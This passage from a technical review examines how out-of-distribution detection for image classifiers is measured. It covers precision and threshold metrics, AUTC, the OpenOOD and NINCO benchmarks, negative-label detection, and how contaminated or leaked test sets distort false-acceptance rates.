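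*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured how large this mistake can be by applying a detector to three pools of data tied to US economic announcements. In two pools, where positives made up 100% and 82% of the data, its average precision was 95.5%. In the third, where they made up 10.5%, its precision was 18.3%. A calculation from the detector's error rates and the 10.5% share had predicted 17.7%.

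*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, combines the two versions of AUPR into their harmonic mean, which it calls a balanced metric. This mean still depends on the share of OOD inputs, and would be 93% and 75% for the two tests in the table. Cai and colleagues instead report AUPR separately for each OOD share they test, so readers can pick the one closest to their own situation.

### Detection error

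*Detection error* combines the two error rates into one number. Liang and colleagues average the two rates at the 95% threshold, so their score is always 2.5 percentage points plus half the false-acceptance rate and adds no information to FPR95. It also makes poor results look better, since a false-acceptance rate of 34.7% becomes a detection error of 19.9%.

The other definition, in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), takes the minimum over all thresholds:

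detection error = min over τ of [ ½ P(S_ID ≤ τ) + ½ P(S_OOD > τ) ]

The minimum is 17.1% for detector A, at a threshold that accepts 83% of ID inputs, and 14.6% for B, at a threshold that accepts 92%. This version does describe a single operating point, and it separates A from B where AUROC doesn't. However, finding the best threshold requires OOD data, and the halves in the formula are appropriate only if ID and OOD inputs are equally common.

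The best threshold depends heavily on the share of inputs that are OOD. If 1% are OOD, detector A makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold that accepts practically all ID inputs and 93% of OOD inputs. Its total error is then just under 1%, barely better than having no detector. A low overall error is of little use to someone for whom a false acceptance is much worse than a false rejection.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

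*Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) objects that the usual metrics give little weight to the threshold. It proposes the *Area Under the Threshold Curve* (AUTC), which penalises a detector for giving ID and OOD inputs similar scores.

AUROC doesn't measure how far apart ID and OOD scores are, because it depends only on their order. If every ID input scores higher than every OOD input, AUROC is 100% whether the gap between the groups is wide or tiny. A wide gap is useful when, for example, a clinic sets its threshold in advance and a new camera then shifts all the scores a little. A threshold in the middle of the gap will still work.

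The software library pytorch-ood computes AUTC by rescaling all the test scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then plots the two error rates against the threshold, measures the area under each curve and averages the two areas. Lower is better. The area under the false-acceptance curve is simply the mean OOD score, and the area under the false-rejection curve is 1 minus the mean ID score. AUTC therefore reduces to:

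AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean ID score − mean OOD score))

The pytorch-ood documentation for *AUTC* gives an example in which ID and OOD scores are each spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The gap between the intervals is 1 in one case and 9 in the other. AUROC is 100% and FPR95 is 0% in both cases, but AUTC is 0.165 for the narrow gap and 0.045 for the wide one. The AUTC formula gives almost exactly these values.

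One weakness of AUTC is that rescaling makes it depend on the two most extreme scores in the test. If the detector correctly gave just one of the 1,000 OOD inputs in the narrow-gap example a much more extreme score, widening the full range from 3 to 30, AUTC would worsen from 0.165 to about 0.47, close to the 0.5 that indicates no difference in means.

AUTC can also change with the size of the test, because larger tests contain more extreme scores. For both detectors A and B, it is about 0.36 with 100 inputs of each kind and about 0.40 with 10,000. AUTC therefore fails to separate A from B, just as AUROC does, and for a similar reason. AUROC weights all levels of ID acceptance equally and AUTC weights all threshold values equally, including those nobody would use.

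Another objection to AUTC is that it can change when no decision does. Paplhám and colleagues point out that AUROC and FPR95 depend on a score only through its ROC curve. Squaring all 40 scores in the worked example keeps their order, so every threshold on the old scores has a matching one on the new scores that accepts exactly the same pictures. This leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged, but AUTC falls from 0.310 to 0.296. Comparing an MSP detector's AUTC with an energy detector's therefore partly compares the scales of their scores.

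Few researchers seem to have adopted AUTC. It is built into pytorch-ood, and Hahn, Voets and colleagues discuss it in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on welding. They note that AUTC ignores whether the model classifies ID inputs correctly, and they propose their own score based on how far the model's accuracy drops on OOD data. Elsewhere, the older metrics remain in use. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) lists five metrics, none of them AUTC. Wang and colleagues use AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, and Paplhám and colleagues still call AUROC the standard metric in 2026. AUTC addresses a real gap in AUROC, but it measures the distance between two averages, which is a crude measure of how safely someone can place a threshold.

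### From an error rate to the share of OOD inputs accepted

None of these scores gives the proportion of accepted inputs that are OOD. For a user who acts on every accepted input, that may be the most important number. Calculating it takes the two error rates at the chosen threshold and π, the share of all incoming inputs that are OOD:

OOD share of accepted inputs = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α))

For a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs, as B does, 10,000 inputs would divide as follows:

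| OOD share of all inputs | OOD inputs accepted | ID inputs accepted | OOD share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 9,405 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 500 | 7,600 | 6% |
| 50% | 1,250 | 4,750 | 21% |

If OOD inputs are rare, very few of the accepted inputs are OOD, even at a false-acceptance rate of 25%. The 0.3% figure is low mostly because OOD inputs are rare, since without a detector only 1% of accepted inputs would be OOD. Whatever the proportion of OOD inputs, the detector multiplies the odds that an input is OOD by β/(1 − α), which is 0.26 here and 0.42 for detector A.

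The *open space risk*, which Zhang and colleagues define in OpenOOD v1.5 as the quantity an OOD detector should minimise, is closely related. They adapt it from earlier work on classification. With f(x) equal to 1 if the detector accepts x and 0 if it rejects it, the risk is:

R = ∫ f(x) p_out(x) dx / ( ∫ f(x) p_out(x) dx + ∫ f(x) p_in(x) dx ) = β / (β + 1 − α)

The formula omits π, so it gives the OOD share of accepted inputs when half of all inputs are OOD. At the 95% threshold, this risk is 21% for B and 30% for A. A user who took B's 21% as a forecast would greatly overestimate the risk if only 1% of inputs were OOD.

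Minimising this risk alone would also favour detectors that reject too many ID inputs. Raising detector A's threshold until it accepted only 5% of ID inputs would cut its risk from 30% to 0.4% but make it nearly useless. The definition therefore needs a minimum level of ID acceptance. Once that level is set, the risk rises and falls with the false-acceptance rate, so both rank detectors in the same order. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers report established metrics such as AUROC more often than the risk, even though A and B differ in risk but have the same AUROC.

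## Which datasets are used for testing, and what error rates do they give?

Because β depends on the OOD data, every measured false-acceptance rate belongs to a *benchmark pair* of one ID dataset and one OOD dataset. To build a pair, a researcher takes a labelled dataset as ID, trains a classifier on one part of it and keeps another part for testing. The OOD images usually come from a second public dataset that has no classes in common with the first. The researcher has to remove any OOD images that do show an ID class. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left 1,203 images out of TinyImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR.

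This method takes little work because it uses images that are already collected and labelled. But two datasets rarely differ only in their classes. They may also differ in sharpness, cropping or style, and a detector can score well by picking up on those differences instead of the unfamiliar objects.

### From improvised pairs to OpenOOD

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the MSP baseline in 2016 and tested it on dataset pairs they put together themselves, such as CIFAR-10 with photographs of scenes. A year later, Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet and of LSUN, another collection of scenes. Zhang and colleagues later excluded the resized sets because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Researchers in open-set recognition often split a single dataset instead, for instance by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing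 on the other four. This removes differences in source but leaves very few classes in the test.

Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern, which made results from different papers hard to compare. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, prescribes these pairs:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
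| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet (all 1,000 classes, or a subset of 200) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. The iNaturalist images show plants, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs. Each near group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, so the two differ mainly in their classes. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection.

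OpenOOD sets aside some images from TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O for tuning, and also uses images from these datasets for testing. Lee and Kang (2026) checked whether this gives tuned detectors an unfair advantage in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They found practically no advantage for a detector with a single adjustable constant, since its average AUROC stayed within 0.02 points when they chose the constant on entirely different datasets.

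### Are the near sets really harder?

Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD test sets for CIFAR into near and far by content. The near sets, such as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far sets show digits, patterns or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to sort its OOD sets this way, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed on them. The finding that near-OOD images are harder for ImageNet classifiers is therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

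Sorting datasets into near and far groups by content doesn't guarantee that the far group is easier to detect. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured an MSP AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, so the far group was slightly harder. Lee and Kang report false-acceptance rates for the same kind of classifier, a ResNet-18. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 78% of CIFAR-10 images and 88% of handwritten digits, although no CIFAR-100 class looks much like a digit.

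Sorting datasets by difficulty has a different problem because the order depends on the network. Textures is in the far group for ImageNet, but several newer networks wrongly accept more of its images than of NINCO's, even with the best detector for each.

### What OpenOOD found

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found no overall winner. ASH, a detector that sets small values in a network's features to zero before computing a score, reached an AUROC of 95.7% on ImageNet's far group, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On CIFAR-10's far group, ASH scored 78.5% and MSP 90.7%. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, scored higher than MSP on CIFAR-10's near group (90.6% against 88.0%) but lower on ImageNet's near group (71.1% against 76.0%).

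Progress has been slower on near-OOD images. ASH's AUROC on ImageNet's near-OOD group was only 78.2%. The best result in the study, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains a classifier on altered copies of its training images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety in training makes a network rely less on superficial features, which OOD images may share.

Some methods also train on a separate set of OOD images. The best known, outlier exposure, had the highest AUROC, 88.3%, on CIFAR-100's near group. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its OOD training images resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two test sets in that group. On the far group, which looks quite different, it scored 81.4%, lower than several methods that use no OOD training data.

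Researchers still use these pairs. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Park, Jung and colleagues tested a detector based on how sharply a network's output curves around an input. Their best version had an average AUROC 1.6 points higher than the best older detector across OpenOOD's four in-distribution datasets. On the full ImageNet with a ResNet-50, however, ASH (2023) had an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 88.3% for the best of the new versions.

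### False-acceptance rates on OpenOOD's ImageNet pairs

OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 figures count rejected ID images. Park and colleagues copy their baseline figures from OpenOOD and list an average FPR95 of 57% for MSP on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Lee and Kang list 69% for the same detector and type of network, although the AUROCs are almost equal (81.6% and 81.1%). Most of the gap is probably because Lee and Kang count accepted OOD images instead.

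These are some of Lee and Kang's false-acceptance rates when 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs are accepted. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score with every feature vector rescaled to the same length. ConvNeXtV2-B is newer than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| OOD dataset | ResNet-50, MSP | ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | ConvNeXtV2-B, MSP | ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
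| SSB-hard (near) | 85.0% | 89.8% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 76.4% | 75.1% | 45.4% | 25.4% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 52.9% | 49.4% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Textures (far) | 66.3% | 5.7% | 48.6% | 29.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 64.1% | 46.3% | 26.4% | 9.1% |

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. On iNaturalist, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis++ with ResNet-50 lowers false acceptance by about three percentage points, while keeping MSP and switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXtV2-B lowers it by over 40. Mahalanobis++ accepts 92.6% of the iNaturalist images when used with MobileNetV3-L, a small network designed for phones. The newer ConvNeXtV2-B is not better on every dataset, since ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis++ accepts far fewer texture images.

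The newer network, ConvNeXtV2-B, also has an advantage on SSB-hard. It was trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's categories, before its final training on the 1,000 classes. The images count as OOD because none of the classifier's labels fits them, but the network was probably trained on many of their categories earlier. A rate of 49% on SSB-hard therefore doesn't predict how the detector would do on objects that are new to the network.

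### Adding altered pictures of known classes

OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* test adds pictures with covariate shift to the ID side, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, and leaves the OOD side unchanged. For ImageNet, it adds ImageNet-R (other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs), which Averly and Chao also used. It also adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur or noise, at five levels of severity.

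A detector now has to accept a corrupted picture of a dog and still reject a picture of an animal that isn't in ImageNet. If altered pictures score lower than ordinary ones, the threshold has to drop to accept 95% of the enlarged ID set, so the detector also accepts more OOD images. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the detector accepted 36% of OOD inputs. If half of the ID inputs are altered and their scores are centred on 1 instead of 2, the threshold drops from 0.36 to −0.34 and the false-acceptance rate rises to 63%, although the OOD scores haven't changed.

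Zhang and colleagues found that the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points. MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result was 69.7%, from a classifier trained with AugMix and a detector that compares an image's features with a template for each class.

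Zhang and colleagues conclude that current detectors tend to mistake altered pictures of known classes for OOD ones. They object because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and because a classifier's ability to handle blur is useless if the detector rejects blurred images. However, their ResNet-50 labelled only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary images, so even a perfect detector would let through wrong labels for nearly half of the enlarged set.

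The full-spectrum test also fits awkwardly with OpenOOD's formal definition. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region of inputs and labels contains more than that share of the distribution and practically none of the ID data. Under a strict reading, heavily corrupted images of dogs could also be OOD, since hardly any ordinary ImageNet photographs look like them.

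### One strong model on eleven OOD datasets

Rozumnyi and colleagues report the widest set of recent false-acceptance rates for ImageNet. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight networks and reported the best detector for every OOD dataset. EVA02-L, which has 305 million parameters, was the most accurate classifier of the eight. The table compares it with ResNet50, the oldest, and gives the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

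| OOD dataset | Images | EVA02-L | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 10,000 | 1.2% | 31.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 44.9% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 64.1% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 33.7% |
| Places | 10,000 | 25.3% | 64.9% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 73.1% |
| Species | 10,000 | 40.2% | 63.7% |
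| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 63.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 80.2% |

The same network accepts about one out-of-distribution image in 80 on the first dataset and about two in three on the last. Some of the older datasets contain pictures of ImageNet classes, which raises their error rates, but this can't explain all of such a wide range.

These figures make the detectors look better than they would in practice, because the detector for each dataset was chosen using that dataset's test results. The eleven EVA02-L results come from six different detectors, but a user has to pick one before knowing what the OOD images will be. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used a single detector for EVA02-L, a relative of Mahalanobis++, it still accepted 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. But its error rate on the hardest of the other datasets was 53.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best detector on IN1k-OOD.

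How a dataset was built also affects comparisons between networks. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet50 confidently placed them in an ImageNet class. It is therefore unsurprising that ResNet50 accepts 69.2% of them and EVA02-L only 18.0%. This gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the two networks than a gap on a dataset chosen without regard to ResNet50's mistakes.

### How Fi-ImageNet-1k was made

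Most OOD test images for ImageNet come from outside the dataset. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead looked for them among ImageNet's own validation images, some of which have wrong labels. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images but could not assign a class to 2,597 of them. Its annotators marked 474 of these as showing none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

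That wasn't enough to call them OOD, so a new team checked each image in three stages:

1. Two annotators examined the image separately. Each judged it to be OOD, ID or ambiguous, and had to name the object if it was OOD.
2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. Unless all three then reached the same verdict, the image counted as ambiguous.

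The annotators saw five kinds of evidence: a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. In one case, a fish originally labeled "electric ray" was a Denison barb.

After the check, the team kept 655 images of 522 kinds of object. It excluded 962 because they showed an ImageNet class and the remaining 980 because they were ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had judged to be outside ImageNet, 197 contained something from one of its classes.

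Over half of the 655 images show a close relative of the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others have stranger labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. The close relatives are slightly harder to detect. When Rozumnyi and colleagues scored the images by the highest softmax probability of vision-language models, the models accepted an average of 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the rest.

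All these images went through the same collection process as ImageNet's other pictures, so a detector can't easily rely on differences in style or resolution. This makes the dataset an unusually clean test for unseen classes, but people who define OOD images as those from a different source distribution would not count these as OOD. ImageNet's training images probably include similar mistakes, so the classifiers may have learned from a few tayras labelled as weasels.

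The images are also hard cases, because people once accepted all of them as examples of ImageNet classes. The 65% miss rate is therefore probably higher than the rate for ordinary foreign images. It is more relevant where foreign inputs closely resemble known ones, though the set leaves out cases the annotators couldn't settle.

### Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k

The best false-acceptance rates for the eight networks with ImageNet training range from 64.4% to 80.2%. DINOv3-7B has the lowest rate. It has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on unlabelled images, then a single layer was added and trained on the ImageNet classes. It is more than 20 times the size of EVA02-L, but its rate is only 0.6 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error for 655 images.

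More elaborate detectors help a little. With EVA02-L, plain MSP accepts 70.5% of the images and the best of the 21 detectors accepts 65.0%. Pretraining on a larger dataset also helps. In seven comparisons between two versions of the same network, the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K always did better than the one trained only on ImageNet, by 4.7 points on average. None of the 30 classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an error rate below 64.4%.

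Eight vision-language models with no special training on ImageNet were also tested, using seven scores based only on the names of the known classes. The models' lowest error rates ranged from 87.0% for the smallest CLIP model to 71.8% for SigLIP2-g and a related model. These models can do better if the detector also uses names for things outside ImageNet.

### Detection with negative labels

A *negative label* is the name of something that is not a known class. The method, called NegLabel, works as follows:

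1. The model turns the image, the 1,000 class names and a list of negative labels into vectors in the same space.
2. For each name t, the detector measures the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's, divides by 0.01 and takes the exponential. This gives a(x, t), and the division makes small differences in similarity count for a lot.
3. The score is the known classes' share of the total:

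s(x) = Σ a(x, class names) / [ Σ a(x, class names) + Σ a(x, negative labels) ]

Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.25 to the next-best class name (these numbers are invented). A softmax over the class names alone gives "weasel" a probability of about 99%, so the detector accepts the image. If "tayra" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.32, that probability drops to about 12%. A negative label such as "teapot", with a similarity of 0.10, would have practically no effect. The list of negative labels therefore has to contain a name that fits the image nearly as well as the best class name, or better.

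Negative labels that are close to ID labels also lower the scores of ID images. If an image of a weasel has a similarity of 0.33 to "weasel" and 0.30 to "tayra", its score is about 95% instead of nearly 100%. When many ID images score lower, the threshold has to drop, and the detector accepts more OOD images as ID.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The rates are for false acceptance at 95% ID acceptance:

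| Negative labels | Mean of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary entries unlike any class name | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 outside categories from a language model (a related method, EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 look-alikes for each class from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Dictionary entries and look-alikes together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
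| The correct names of the 655 images | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The look-alikes work best because they include terms such as "ticket kiosk" for the class "cash machine". The dictionary method instead keeps the words furthest from every class name, which are of little use for detecting a tayra. The look-alikes might have had an advantage, since GPT-5.4 both wrote them and described the images to the annotators.

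When given the correct names of the foreign objects, SigLIP2-g accepts only 6.0% of the images. Nobody has a list of these names in advance, so the method can't be used as a detector in practice, but the result shows that the model's vectors contain enough information to tell most of these objects from the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the choice of negative labels is what limits detection.

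That is probably right, but a longer list may not solve the problem. The list of correct names has only 522 entries, all relevant. When the team increased the number of look-alikes, the average false-acceptance rate levelled off near 59% at 20 to 40 per class, then rose to 60.9% with every available candidate, about 74 per class. Longer lists may include more of the right names, but they also include more names that fit ID images.

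The best list also depends on the OOD data. On the iNaturalist plants, the dictionary entries gave an average false-acceptance rate of 1.2% and the look-alikes 40.4%, whereas the look-alikes had the lower rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k. On NINCO, the combined list did best, at 40.7%, though EVA02-L accepts only 16.9% of the same images without any negative labels. Across 13 other OOD datasets, the combined list averaged 46.8% and the dictionary entries alone 47.2%.

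## How do faulty test sets distort the measured rate?

Some of the false acceptances in the previous section were probably not mistakes. If an image labelled OOD actually shows a known class, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts the acceptance as an error. Other faults, such as resizing artefacts in the OOD images, make a detector look better than it is.

### Known objects in OOD images

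*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. It counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear images (at most 6.7% of any sample).

| OOD dataset | Images with ID content |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
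| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is *categorical*, meaning that the OOD category overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit ImageNet's "mushroom" class. The rest is *incidental*, meaning that the category matches no ImageNet class but an image happens to include a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Deleting categories by name removes only the categorical kind. An earlier team had dropped four overlapping categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20% of the images sampled from that version still showed ID objects.

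Contamination changes the measured false-acceptance rate as follows:

measured rate = c·a + (1 − c)·β

Here c is the share of test images with ID content, a is the share of those images that the detector accepts, and β is the share of genuinely OOD images that it accepts. The measured rate is too high whenever a is larger than β, which is true of any detector that does better than guessing on these images. On Species, a detector that accepted 95% of ID images and no OOD images would have a measured rate of 54%.

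The formula also shows that faulty test images can inflate the measured rate more for better detectors. Suppose 57% of the test images have ID content. A strong detector accepts 95% of those and 10% of the genuinely OOD images, while a weak one accepts 50% and 30%. The strong detector is better on both kinds of image, but its measured rate is 58%, compared with 41% for the weak one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found pictures on which the benchmark penalises the stronger of two networks and rewards the weaker one. One shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, and the stronger network, a Vision Transformer (ViT), recognised them, so the benchmark counted a false acceptance. The weaker network, ResNet-50, classified the picture as "squirrel monkey" with so little confidence that the detector rejected it, and the benchmark counted a success.

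When the team removed the ID images from their samples and retested the ViT, its false-acceptance rate on Species fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated samples had therefore made the Mahalanobis score look about seven points worse, relative to MSP, than it was. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed false acceptances on Species were images containing ID objects. Since 43% of the images were genuinely OOD, the detector's true false-acceptance rate was at most about a third of the measured one.

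The same correction could change some of the figures for EVA02-L in the previous section, but the contamination rate alone isn't enough to calculate it. EVA02-L accepted 48.2% of IN1k-OOD. If it accepted 95% of the images with ID content, its rate on the rest was about 26%, but if it accepted only half of them, its rate on the rest was about 47%. The second case is possible because many of the known objects are small or partly hidden. On SSB-hard, EVA02-L accepted 33.1% of the images, which is less than the estimated share with ID content, so it may not have accepted any genuinely OOD images.

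These estimates depend on a strict definition of OOD. Someone who judged images by their main subject would call a photo of a flying fox OOD regardless of the background, and would find less contamination. But a classifier that answers "orange" has correctly labeled something in the picture, so it seems unfair to count the acceptance as a failure.

The same fault can occur in the ID data. The 655 pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set are OOD images labelled ID. When a detector correctly rejects them, they count towards the 5% of ID images it is allowed to reject, so the threshold ends up slightly too low and the detector accepts more OOD images. The effect is small. If a detector rejects 35% of the 655, they make up about 230 of its 2,500 permitted rejections. Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded these pictures, and the ambiguous ones, from the ID data in their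 own tests.

### Similar images are not necessarily contaminated

A high similarity score doesn't show that an OOD image contains a known object. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared ImageNet with the OOD sets traditionally paired with it (iNaturalist, Places, Textures and SUN, another scene collection). They used a score based on maximum cosine similarity and set a threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the nominally OOD images also passed.

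The team cautions that this result does not estimate how common contamination is. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images, so nearly all the plants that passed must have been OOD. The result reflects the score more than contamination, because the score hardly separates the two groups at that threshold. By contrast, the best detector for EVA02-L accepts only 1.2% of the iNaturalist images.

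De la Jara and colleagues verified one duplicate image shared by Places and ImageNet. They used OpenOOD v1.5 for their main tests, saying that it avoids the known problems with the older sets. This is only partly true, because its near-OOD group includes SSB-hard.

### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet requires checking every image by hand, because automatic filtering would require already having solved OOD detection. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects").

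They first chose 64 categories, 35 from Species and the rest from collections of food, household objects and scenes, or from new web searches. They checked each category against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and excluded it if it fitted any of an ImageNet class's names. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's orangutan class is also called "orangutan", even though its scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals passed because they lack the external ears of ImageNet's sea lions.

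The team then looked at every image in the chosen categories, with a ViT's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the 1,000 classes. They removed ambiguous images, images with even a partly visible ID object, and images that didn't show the intended subject, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images. They also released 2,715 OOD images from their cleaned samples of eleven older datasets.

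The ViT's guesses may have made the checkers better at spotting objects that networks recognise than objects that networks miss. Any contamination left in NINCO is therefore more likely to come from objects that networks miss, which inflate a detector's error rate less.

NINCO's overall rate still doesn't estimate what a user would experience, because its categories were chosen to be difficult and varied, and there is no way to draw a random sample of everything a detector might meet. The NINCO paper recommends publishing a separate rate for each category. For a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, these rates ranged from 0% for several categories to 98% for Galápagos fur seals.

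The best detector for that ViT also changed, from ViM (which combines features and logits) on the older datasets to the Mahalanobis score on NINCO. Some of that change may come from NINCO's different categories rather than from the cleaning.

### A trained class labelled OOD

A more extreme fault is to label an entire training class as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports this fault in a test of a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off different parts of a network and measures how much the network's internal representation of a document changes. Its AUROC was 32.6% with memos as the OOD class, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

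The network had trained on memos, and memos were also in the *fit set*, the ID data from which the detector learns what is normal. The detector was therefore right to accept them. Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and the fit set, retrained the network and tested again:

| Detector | AUROC with memos in the fit set | AUROC with memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
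| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| KNN | 63.4% | 92.4% |

Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the original network had never seen, had a similar effect and raised the perturbation detector's AUROC to 93.6%. The underlying method's own evaluation did not have this fault because its OOD class had been held out of training.

When both groups in a test come from trained classes, the AUROC should be near 50%. It can be higher or lower depending on how typical the mislabelled class is of the training data. Memos scored as more typical than the other documents, which pushed the AUROC below 50%.

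Balachandran proposes a test for this leak that doesn't require retraining the network:

1. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data, using the network's features and the true labels. Its AUROC must be at least 95%.
2. Fit the Mahalanobis and KNN detectors to the ID data without those labels. The better of the two must have an AUROC below 65%.

A class has probably leaked into the training data if a linear classifier can pick it out almost perfectly but an ordinary detector treats it as normal. The classifier succeeds because a network learns to separate the classes it trains on. When a class is new but merely hard to detect, the linear classifier usually separates it less well. For example, detectors did little better than guessing on a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, and the linear classifier reached only 88.2%.

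In a trial with known answers, the test flagged 18 of 20 leaked classes and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. The two misses were both the CIFAR-10 cat class, in two different networks. Cat features lie towards the edge of the training data, so a detector ranks them as fairly unusual even when cats are in the fit set. The 52 cases come from only four trained networks, so they are not independent.

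The thresholds came from the memo case, but even there the test flagged the memos in only two of five runs when it used the network's ordinary features. A better check is to remove the suspect class from the fit set and refit the detector. In the trial, the better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class included and between 81% and 100% without it.

Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard benchmark pairs, none of which involved ImageNet. It flagged only one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and both measurements were close to their thresholds. Balachandran attributes this to the pair's difficulty, since CIFAR-100's narrow classes overlap considerably with CIFAR-10's broad ones. A leak would be surprising in any of these pairs because the OOD images come from separate datasets that never enter the fit set. Leaks are more likely when someone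 makes a new test by splitting one dataset into classes.

### Held-out classes that look normal

Splitting one dataset can cause trouble even if the OOD class is properly held out. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, fitted detectors to all but one class of a dataset and used the remaining class as the anomaly, repeating this for every class. They propose an index of how thoroughly the classes are mixed together. For each image i, they find the k most similar images and calculate:

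leakage of image i = (number of those k images with a different label) / k

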